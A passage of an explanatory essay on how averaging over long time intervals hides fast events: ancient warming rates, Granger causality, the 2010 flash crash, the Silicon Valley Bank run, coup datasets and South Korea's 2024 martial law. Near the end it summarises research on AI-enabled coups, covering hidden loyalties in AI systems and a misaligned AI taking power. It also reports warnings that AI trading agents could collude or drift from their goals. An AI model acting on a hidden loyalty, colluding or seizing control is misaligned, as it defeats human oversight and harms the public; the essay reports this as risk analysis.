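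The same problem affects comparisons between modern and ancient warming. Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, collected 194 temperature changes from 93 publications, covering the past 476 million years. Across time spans from 100 years to more than 10 million years, the measured rate fell as the span grew, with an exponent of −0.90, so a span ten times longer gave about one-eighth the rate.

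Kemp and colleagues avoided the division problem by also comparing the size of each change with its time span. Changes over spans ten times longer were only about 26 percent larger, which confirms the exponent. The link held when they added random errors of up to about 4 degrees to the temperature changes and 50 percent to the time spans. The sample could be biased because researchers publish the changes they find worth reporting, but the largest changes between pairs of readings in 27 ocean records grew with time in much the same way.

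About 252 million years ago, during the largest known mass extinction, the surface ocean warmed by about 10 degrees in 60,000 years. The modern surface ocean warmed by 0.35 degrees in 50 years, which is 42 times faster. But the ancient warming was measured over a time span 1,200 times longer. With an exponent of −0.90, that difference alone would lower the measured rate about 590-fold, which is more than enough to explain the 42-fold gap. Kemp and colleagues conclude that the ancient warming was probably faster than today's during some decades.

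The correction is too rough to prove this. It implies a change of about 5 degrees in 50 years, and it extends the trend to time spans shorter than any in the geological data. The ancient figures also come from single sites, where temperatures vary more than the global average does.

Anyone claiming that today's warming is unprecedented therefore has to specify a time interval. Coarse records can support the claim that the ocean has not sustained the modern pace of warming for 60,000 years at a time, but they cannot show whether any 50-year period matched it. In Kemp and colleagues' collection, the few geological rates above the modern global rate all come from roughly the last 12,000 years, where researchers can measure changes over less than 500 years.

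Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the size of the warming instead of its speed. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* (2021) notes that the peak rates of ancient warming over decades or even millennia are hard to recover. It puts the threshold for a mass extinction at 5.2 degrees of warming, which the world would reach around 2100 in a scenario of heavy fossil fuel use.

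Claims that technology is speeding up need the same care. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gathered 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads, clay pipes and houses, and these rates also fell as the interval grew. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely, so they can measure recent change over shorter intervals, which partly explains why it looks faster. Technologies still changed faster than animals when Perreault compared them over equal intervals. In a thousand years, a typical dimension of an artefact changes by about 42 percent, and one of an animal by about 6 percent.

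### Wrong causes and missing speeds

When a modeller fits equations to averaged data, the averaging can change which variable seems to drive which. Economists often test the direction of influence with Granger causality. X Granger-causes Y if adding past values of X to past values of Y improves a forecast of Y.

A river might have one gauge in the mountains and another in a town one day downstream. Both normally record 10 units of water a day, or 70 in a week that runs from Monday to Sunday. One week the river rises on Sunday, and the mountain gauge records 17 units that day and 77 for the week. The town's total is still 70 because the extra water arrives on Monday, in the next week. If the extra 7 units had passed the mountain gauge on Monday and Tuesday of the first week instead, both totals would be 77 and the high water would have passed the town before the week ended.

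High water tends to last for several days, so if the river rises in the mountains on Sunday, its flow there is more likely to be high the next week. In weekly data, only the town's total indicates whether the rise came late in the week. Using that total therefore improves the forecast for the mountain gauge, so a Granger test indicates that the river in the town influences the river in the mountains. As *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) explains, Tiao and Wei proved in 1976 that adding up data over time can make a one-way influence look two-way.

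Long time steps can also hide a real feedback loop. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) gives the example of a shock that passes from X to Y in one second and back to X in the next. If readings are taken only every other second, both steps fall into the same reading, and X and Y seem to move together, with neither coming first. In a market where falling prices force sales that push prices lower within minutes, daily data would show a large fall and heavy selling on the same day, but not that each was driving the other.

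*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated a system in which one variable drives another, then skipped or averaged data points. Standard Granger tests could report a false influence, but two alternatives that measure the difference in strength between the two directions did not. These alternatives cannot show whether a weaker influence also runs in the other direction. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) notes that statisticians have worked much more on reconstructing fast data from slow data than on recovering causes from it.

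Coarse data can also make a fast parameter impossible to estimate. If a disturbance halves every hour, one part in 17 million is left after a day, and if it halves every two hours, one part in 4,096 is left. In daily readings with an error of 1 percent, both look like zero. The modeller can tell that the halving time is much less than a day, but not whether it is one hour or two. But a disturbance that halves every ten days still has 93 percent of its size after a day, so daily data are enough to estimate how fast it decays.

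### The same yearly risk in two weeks

Averaging can also hide when a risk is high. Suppose two reservoirs each have a 5 percent chance of overflowing this year. The risk is the same every week at the first, but at the second it all falls in the two weeks when the snow melts. A record with one figure per year, like the country-year data that political scientists use, shows the same risk for both.

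The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate λ, like the recovery rate in the epidemic models, gives a probability of 1 − exp(−λ · T) that the event happens within a time T. This probability is 5 percent when λ · T is 0.0513. The hazard rate is then 0.1 percent a week if the risk is spread evenly over 52 weeks, but 26 times as high, or 2.6 percent a week, if the same risk is confined to two weeks.

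The difference can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose an overflow would cost 100 million euros, and the operator can prevent one by keeping the water low, which loses 1 million euros of electricity a week. In the first valley, each week of low water prevents an expected loss of about 0.1 million euros, so it is not worthwhile. In the second, two weeks of low water cost 2 million and prevent an expected loss of 5 million. An operator with only the yearly figure would compare the 52 million cost of keeping the water low all year with the 5 million benefit, and do nothing.

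The timing of the risk also affects how much of it remains after a quiet spell. If the first valley has no overflow for half the year, about half of its risk remains. In the second valley, the risk ends as soon as the snow has melted.

Knowing the higher weekly hazard helps the operator only if they also know when it applies. If the two dangerous weeks could fall at any time of year and give no warning, the chance of an overflow in the coming week starts out at about 0.1 percent in both valleys. A finer record helps if it shows which season the dangerous weeks fall in or reveals a warning sign, such as the depth of the snow.

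## Why do financial risk models miss flash crashes and one-day bank runs?

A flash crash can be missing from daily records because prices recover before the market closes. A bank run does lasting damage, but the supervisors' main stress tests have no equation for depositors who withdraw their money because others are withdrawing theirs. Data recorded at shorter intervals therefore help much more with crashes than with runs.

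### From 2:32 to 3:08 on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt. The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length. A mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

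The table tracks the futures market, with times in New York time. The figures for the last 15 seconds before the pause come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the lowest price comes from CME Group, which owns the exchange.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The index falls another 1.7 percent. |
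| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 points. Buy orders have shrunk from 6 billion dollars in the morning to 58 million. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

Some shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in shares at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

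The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell as much as nearly 1,000 points, or 9 percent, below the previous day's close, but ended the day down 348 points, or 3 percent, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Part of the 9 percent drop came before the crash. In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the E-mini fell by about 5 percent.

### Selling that fed on its own volume

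Kirilenko and colleagues grouped the 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week by trading volume and number of contracts held. Sixteen high-frequency traders and about 190 slower market makers bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for 45 percent of the volume. But together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45.

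In the minutes before the crash, investors building up or reducing large positions tried to sell about 30,000 more futures contracts than other such investors wanted to buy. Most of the excess went to traders who probably bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders also bought at first. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. Yet the second-by-second relationship between their trading and the price was the same as on the previous three days. The market could crash without unusual behavior from them because the selling was too large for the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers.

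The program's volume rule made this worse. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program counted these trades as volume.

A simplified version shows how selling can feed on itself. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and m the number of times each contract it sells changes hands:

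sₙ₊₁ = 0.09 · (V + m · sₙ)

If V is 10,000 contracts a minute and m is 1, sales settle at 989 a minute. If m is 10, they settle at 9,000. If m is above about 11, sales rise every minute until the program runs out of contracts. According to the regulators, the program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company, which took account of price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

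Nanex, a data company, argued that the program was not to blame because it only placed offers and waited for buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had records of the program's own trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders on the day of the crash without intending to fill them. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

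### What daily and quarterly figures record

In a series of closing prices, 6 May 2010 looks bad but unremarkable. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the E-mini returned −3.05 percent that day, while the gap between its highest and lowest price was 9.82 percent. The month's largest fall in closing prices came two weeks later, on 20 May, when the S&P 500 closed 3.9 percent down after an ordinary day of selling.

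Much like the hypothetical 20-minute dip, the 5 percent fall and its recovery lowered the day's mean price by less than 0.2 percent and the quarterly mean by about 0.003 percent. The S&P 500 lost about 12 percent that quarter, but the loss took weeks of trading, so a quarterly chart shows a decline with no sign of the crash.

Value at risk is a common measure of how much a portfolio could lose. If a bank's one-day value at risk is 10 million euros at 99 percent, the bank expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Banks often estimate it from past daily changes between closing prices. Closing prices may be the right ones to use for a fund that holds its shares overnight. But an investor with borrowed money can be forced to sell at 2:45 for less than the closing price, and the daily change does not include that extra loss.

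### Crashes that last less than a second

Much shorter crashes are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues report 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. That is about 15 per trading day across the whole market. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and fall by more than 0.8 percent. Spikes had to meet the same thresholds in the upward direction.

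Crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and price spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds were especially frequent. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a transition to a market where only machines can respond fast enough, so trading programs crowd into the same few strategies.

Later researchers have questioned the explanation for mini flash crashes more than the number counted. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Guhr and colleagues, 2018) found that a single large order caused most of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events studied. This can happen without feedback between programs, because a big order uses up the best offers and then trades at worse ones. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years and likewise found that liquidity, meaning how much others are ready to buy or sell near the current price, plays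 the dominant role.

Even millisecond records can mislead, because trades take place on many exchanges and each reports to the public record with its own delay. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows half a second of trading in the shares of Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in which trades made one after another reached the system-wide record at the same moment. A researcher who relies on the reporting times could mistake the order of events, and therefore their cause.

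### A run that did not reverse

After the flash crash, buyers returned within minutes because little had changed at the companies whose shares had fallen. A bank run is harder to reverse. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so if many customers want their money at once, it has to borrow or sell assets quickly. Sales at a loss weaken the bank, which gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw their money.

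Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. About 94 percent of the value of its deposits was above the government insurance limit. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday, 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by Friday morning, when the state regulator closed the bank.

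The usual international safeguard is the liquidity coverage ratio, which the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals expected in 30 days of stress. The rule assumes that companies withdraw 40 percent of the uninsured deposits they don't need for daily business, and that depositors withdraw smaller shares of most other ordinary deposits.

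A hazard rate, the daily rate at which the remaining deposits leave, can be used to compare withdrawals over periods of different length. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost about 10 percent of its deposits in 16 days.

| Case | Share of remaining deposits | Period | Hazard rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 16 days | 0.7% |
| Basel rule, uninsured company deposits | 40% | 30 days | 1.7% |
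| Silicon Valley Bank, 9 March 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 29% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, requests for 10 March | 81% | 1 day | 164% |

On the first day, money left Silicon Valley Bank at 17 times the rate the rule assumes for the least stable company deposits. The withdrawals requested for the second day imply a rate more than five times that of the first. This acceleration is typical of a feedback loop, and a single percentage for 30 days cannot represent it.

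### The rules that applied to Silicon Valley Bank

The liquidity coverage ratio did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank because US regulators had eased the rules for banks of its size in 2019. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have fallen 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. A test with a 30-day horizon would thus have given a warning of the two-day run, even though it assumed far slower withdrawals.

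The bank had to run its own liquidity stress tests, with horizons from overnight to one year. It repeatedly failed them from the middle of 2022, and its managers responded partly by choosing milder assumptions, so testing short horizons was not enough to protect it. The bank was also unprepared to raise cash quickly. On the day of the run, it tried to move assets to the Federal Reserve as security for an emergency loan but ran out of time.

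The review concluded that social media, closely connected depositors and instant transfers may have permanently changed how fast runs happen. In its October 2023 report on the turmoil, the Basel Committee also pointed to the unprecedented speed of withdrawals. It noted that the liquidity coverage ratio was never meant to cover every extreme run, and left possible changes to the rule for further work.

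In January 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises American national banks, suggested an additional requirement covering a five-day stress. The same month, the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and former officials, proposed that banks place enough assets with the central bank in advance to let them borrow the full amount of their deposits and other funding that could be withdrawn in a run. The Group of Thirty's proposal doesn't depend on predicting how quickly customers will withdraw their money.

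### Stress tests in quarters

The Federal Reserve's main stress test measures capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, in quarterly steps. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. The bank held 173 billion dollars of deposits at the end of 2022 and had failed by the end of the next quarter.

The stress test would not have produced the run even if it had been calculated daily, because it models losses and income in a hypothetical recession and assumes that banks can still get funding. For sudden market falls, it applies a separate set of price changes to banks with large trading businesses and books the losses in the first quarter. The test therefore takes the size of the fall as an input and leaves out any selling the fall might set off.

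In 2024, the Federal Reserve ran an exploratory exercise in which large banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep their deposits. The exercise did not model customers withdrawing those deposits in a single day. An April 2025 proposal would average each bank's results over two years to make capital requirements less erratic, but it would not address fast events such as bank runs.

In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked banks, insurers and funds how they would react to a market shock lasting ten business days. In a second round, participants learned how others' actions would affect them and could change their own. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes such multi-round simulations as increasingly important. They cover a shorter period and include the reactions missing from other risk models.

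### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits trading after a large price move. The one that stopped E-mini trading at 2:45:28 was designed to detect stop-loss orders that would trigger one another. If such a chain would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction.

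The price stopped falling right after the pause, which is good evidence that a few seconds can be enough to stop a fall. But this is one case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. The pause also did not protect individual shares. CME Group notes that the New York Stock Exchange switched to slower trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, in Accenture 18 seconds later and in 3M at 2:50:36, yet all three kept falling as orders moved to other markets, which may have had fewer buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists better coordination of circuit breakers between markets as one of the regulators' lessons.

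In 2010, the US also had a circuit breaker that stopped trading across the whole stock market after a fall of 10 percent, but not if the fall came after 2:30 in the afternoon. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 percent, measured from the previous close. They also introduced price limits for individual shares, which for most large companies are 5 percent above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes.

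These rules have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, the single-share rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. The pauses made it harder to tell what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and investment firms found that it had worked as intended and saw no sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt.

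Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, can make prices fall faster. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening, and the authorities suspended the rule after four days of use. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a approaching halt can speed up a fall. Investors who fear being unable to trade sell earlier, which brings the halt closer still. This effect was probably stronger in China than in America, because China's two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, while the American ones are 6 or 7 apart.

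A pause seems most useful when prices fall because buyers are briefly absent, as in the E-mini. It would do little for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses would have remained after the pause ended. Freezing withdrawals also stops customers from paying wages and bills, and customers who expect a freeze have a reason to withdraw early.

### AI trading agents

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, could respond in ways their owners did not foresee. Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same trigger in similar ways, they could amplify market swings in a crisis, especially if their goals have drifted from the original ones. She raised the possibility of guardrails,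 similar to circuit breakers or "kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed AI models as a possible source of financial instability in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) quotes him as saying that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how AI speculators could coordinate to exploit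 investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

So far these are mostly arguments and models. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets in which AI agents trade, to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding. Even finely recorded past prices are of limited use here because few such agents have traded yet.

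Traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026). The available figures partly support them. In a survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covered financial firms in general, so the shares among trading desks may differ.

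Herding doesn't require agents to replace human traders, though. The sell program of 2010 had a human owner and one narrow task. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November describes similar loops in today's markets. Some hedge funds that had invested borrowed money cut their positions and deepened a fall in AI-related shares, and funds in South Korea that must sell when prices drop showed the same pattern. Business Quarter adds that widespread autonomous systems could make deposits move faster. If customers let an agent move their savings at the first sign of trouble, a run could begin at night or on a weekend, before the bank's managers are at work.

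## Can yearly political data show a coup that takes hours?

Yearly data can show that a coup happened and how the country changed in the following years, but not how long the coup lasted or, often, the order of events within the year. A dataset may also leave out a short failed attempt, depending on how its compilers define a coup.

### Why coups are fast

A few units can start a coup, but most of the army has to go along with it or stand aside. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed and that backing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so they try to join the side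 they expect most others to join.

Suppose an army has ten garrisons, and the first commander rebels. The second will join once one garrison has rebelled, the third once two have, and so on. If each commander takes 20 minutes to hear the news and decide, all ten have joined after three hours. But if the second commander were slightly more cautious and waited for two garrisons, nobody would follow the first, and the coup would fail. A yearly survey of officers' loyalty would give almost the same results in both cases.

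A false claim can change the result. If the plotters seize a television station and convince everyone that five garrisons have already rebelled, five more commanders join within 20 minutes and all ten are in revolt after 100 minutes, even in the more cautious army. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that plotters usually claim control too early to create "self-fulfilling expectations" among military unit leaders. A broadcast can also stop a coup. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose one about seven hours after armed men stormed parliament, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

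Other well-known attempts were also short. The Soviet coup attempt of 1991 lasted three days, and the Turkish one of 2016 collapsed overnight. Both are famous failures, so they do not show how long a typical coup takes.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's theory but objects that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. This stopped working once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him. In Turkey, the rebels seized a major television station and made their broadcast, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh also found that coups led by senior officers succeed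 more often and attributed this to better coordination, but a review in Australian Outlook objects that senior officers may simply command more force. These objections concern who wins a coup and give little reason to expect coups to be slower, since the news that undermined the German and Turkish attempts spread within hours.

### Seven days, and one row per year

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled a widely used list of 457 coup attempts, about half of them successful, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

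Powell and Thyne call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Coders could instead ask whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but the plotters' real aims are hard to establish. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running. Counting days is easier to check, but the outcome can't be recorded until those days have passed. When soldiers in Niger attempted a coup on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne entered it tentatively and promised to add the outcome within a week.

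Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists and could not match 139 reported coups to particular events, because the source gave no day or month and the country had several possible coups that year. For example, one list has a single successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961, while others give three different dates.

Most statistical models of coups use one row per country per year. *Global coups, 1979 to 2010*, a data table in the R package spduration, puts Powell and Thyne's coup data into 5,828 such rows. Each row has a 1 if the country had a successful coup that year and a 0 if it didn't, so two coups in the same year look the same as one, and a coup in January looks the same as one in December.

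Yearly data are better suited to studying a coup's aftermath than the coup itself. Scores on Polity, an index that rates countries from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, changed in about 25 percent of cases in the year of a coup or the two years after it, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Since such changes can take years to appear, a model can detect them without data on the hour of the coup.

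### Six hours in South Korea

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. According to Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, the decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. Troops entered the parliament building, but 190 lawmakers still met and voted at about 01:00 the next morning to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at around 04:30, six hours after declaring it.

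Parliament impeached Yoon that month, and the Constitutional Court upheld the impeachment on 4 April 2025, according to GIGA, a German research institute. GIGA calls the episode a self-coup, an attempt by a sitting leader to seize powers beyond the law. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that a special counsel concluded in December 2025 that Yoon had wanted to eliminate the opposition and monopolise power.

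Six hours is 0.07 percent of a year. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, rates liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and it gave South Korea 0.63 for 2024 (The Korea Times, 2025). If the score were a simple average over time, six hours at zero would have lowered it by less than 0.0005.

The yearly indices still reacted, because experts judge the year's events by their importance as well as their duration. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, cut South Korea's score from 8.09 to 7.75 out of 10. *Korea's democracy rated 'flawed' after martial law* (Kim, 2025) reports that the country's rank fell from 22nd to 32nd of 167. South Korea was now below the 8.00 needed to count as a "full democracy", so it became a "flawed" one. According to Daum's *South Korea no longer 'full democracy'* (2025), the firm blamed both the declaration and the turmoil that followed. A single yearly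 score cannot separate the effect of the six hours from that of the weeks after them.

The Asia Business Daily reported that V-Dem moved South Korea down a category, from liberal to electoral democracy. V-Dem researcher Fabio Angiolillo told the newspaper that the attempt to declare martial law was the decisive point, whether or not anyone used violence. Yet South Korea's rank in V-Dem's index improved. Blue Roof Politics describes a fall from 28th to 47th in the edition covering 2023, and the country then rose to 41st in the edition covering 2024. Someone who saw only the ranks would place the shock in 2023. Ranks also depend on how other countries score, so they are a poor guide to a single event.

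Powell and Thyne's definition excludes the South Korean case because Yoon was the sitting executive and nobody in the military was trying to unseat him. They had removed 52 similar events from the candidates for their original list. More precise dates would not add such cases to the list. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition with a category for self-coups. Its list has 1,161 events, including 472 realised coups and 408 attempts.

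Daily event datasets list protests, arrests and clashes by date. They put Yoon's declaration and parliament's vote on different dates because midnight fell between them. But the vote and the end of martial law, three and a half hours apart, share a date, so a dataset without clock times cannot show which came first.

### Do shorter intervals improve the forecast?

Dated records can be used to count the mistakes that yearly data would cause. Between 1950 and 2019, 70 large non-violent campaigns for regime change began in the same calendar year as a change in the country's Polity score. In 14 of these cases, the score changed before the campaign began, so a yearly model that credits every change to a campaign in the same year would get the order wrong. A model that compares each year's campaigns only with the next year's scores would avoid that error but miss the other 56 changes, which came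 after the campaign began.

The interval can also alter statistical results. In *Time Series Intervals and Statistical Inference* (2004), Stephen Shellman added up records of political conflict and cooperation over different intervals and fitted the same type of model to each version. The interval affected the size of the estimated effects, their statistical significance and the results of Granger tests, as weekly totals did for the two river gauges.

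Shorter intervals have a drawback for forecasting because coups are rare. On the Media reported about 12 attempts a year in the 1960s and no more than three by 2016. With three attempts a year among 190 countries, the share of rows that contain an attempt falls quickly as the interval shortens.

| Interval | Rows per year | Rows for each coup attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 190 | 63 |
| Month | 2,280 | 760 |
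| Day | 69,350 | About 23,000 |

A forecaster who predicts "no coup" for every country and month would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would never warn of a coup. Even a country with ten times the average risk has only a 1.3 percent chance of an attempt in a given month, or about one attempt in six years. Judging a monthly forecast therefore requires data from many countries and years.

Shorter intervals help if the model's inputs change that often. National income and the type of government usually enter such models once a year, so monthly rows would repeat each value twelve times. Protests and news reports change daily and can show that tension is rising. But if Singh is right, a coup's outcome depends on what officers expect one another to do after the plot begins, which no public dataset records in advance.

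ViEWS, a monthly forecasting system run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, predicts deaths in armed conflict, not coups, up to three years ahead. In its competition to forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. Such forecasts are useful for wars but can miss a coup completely. Singh told On the Media that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody the coup. Nobody died when Yoon declared martial law, so a perfect forecast of conflict deaths in South Korea for December 2024 would have been zero.

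### Coups with few human helpers

Past coup plotters needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, delay or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technical experts, a small group might seize power without persuading many humans to help.

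"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace people loyal to the law with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then trust and use. Or a few people, for instance at a leading AI company, could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. The dangers reinforce one another, because exclusive access makes it easier to hide what a system has learned to do.

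A coup that relied on AI systems could be faster than any on the existing lists. In the example of the ten garrisons, the revolt took three hours because each commander waited to see what the others would do. If all ten garrisons relied on AI systems that obeyed the same person, there would be no such delay. In South Korea, lawmakers had two and a half hours between the declaration of martial law and the vote to lift it, which was enough time to reach parliament, but a faster takeover might not leave them that time.

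Preparing for such a coup would probably still take months or years, because armed forces and governments would first have to adopt the systems and give them real authority. Yearly data could reveal that stage if someone recorded who controls the systems and which human approvals remain. Finding a hidden loyalty would require testing the systems themselves, because it would not show up in those records however often they were updated.

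This scenario faces serious objections. Armed forces may keep humans in charge of weapons for a long time, and people who still have to load, repair or approve them can refuse. Rival companies, courts and other branches of government may have comparable AI systems and use them to detect or resist a plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend spreading access in this way, auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, and setting rules that forbid them to help with a coup. Whether these obstacles would stop a coup depends on decisions governments and companies have yet to make.

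The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters could not easily use humans to keep the systems in check during the attempt, so a misaligned AI, one with goals its users did not intend, could take power for itself. This risk might deter plotters who understood it, but others might still bring down the government and then lose control of what replaced it.

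The historical record cannot show how likely a coup is when the plotters need almost nobody's consent. All 457 attempts on Powell and Thyne's original list took place by 2010 and relied on human forces, so a model fitted to them does not represent this kind of plot.

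## Can models of AI takeoff produce a sudden jump in capability?

Most models of AI takeoff cannot produce a sudden jump, because they make capability rise smoothly with research effort or computing power. A takeoff is a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up. In some of these models, capability reaches infinity on a finite date, but it still passes through every level on the way.

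### Growth that reaches infinity

The usual starting point is one equation. A is a measure of AI capability, k sets the pace, and the exponent r describes how strongly a more capable system speeds up further progress:

dA/dt = k · Aʳ

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings get slower and growth falls behind any exponential. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. A then becomes infinite at

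t* = 1 / ((r − 1) · k · A₀^(r−1))

where A₀ is the starting value. Ord calls this singular growth.

With r = 2, k = 1 and A₀ = 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1. Explicit Euler steps never get there.

| Time | Exact solution | Euler, h = 0.1 | Euler, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | no solution | 16,250 | 6.1 |

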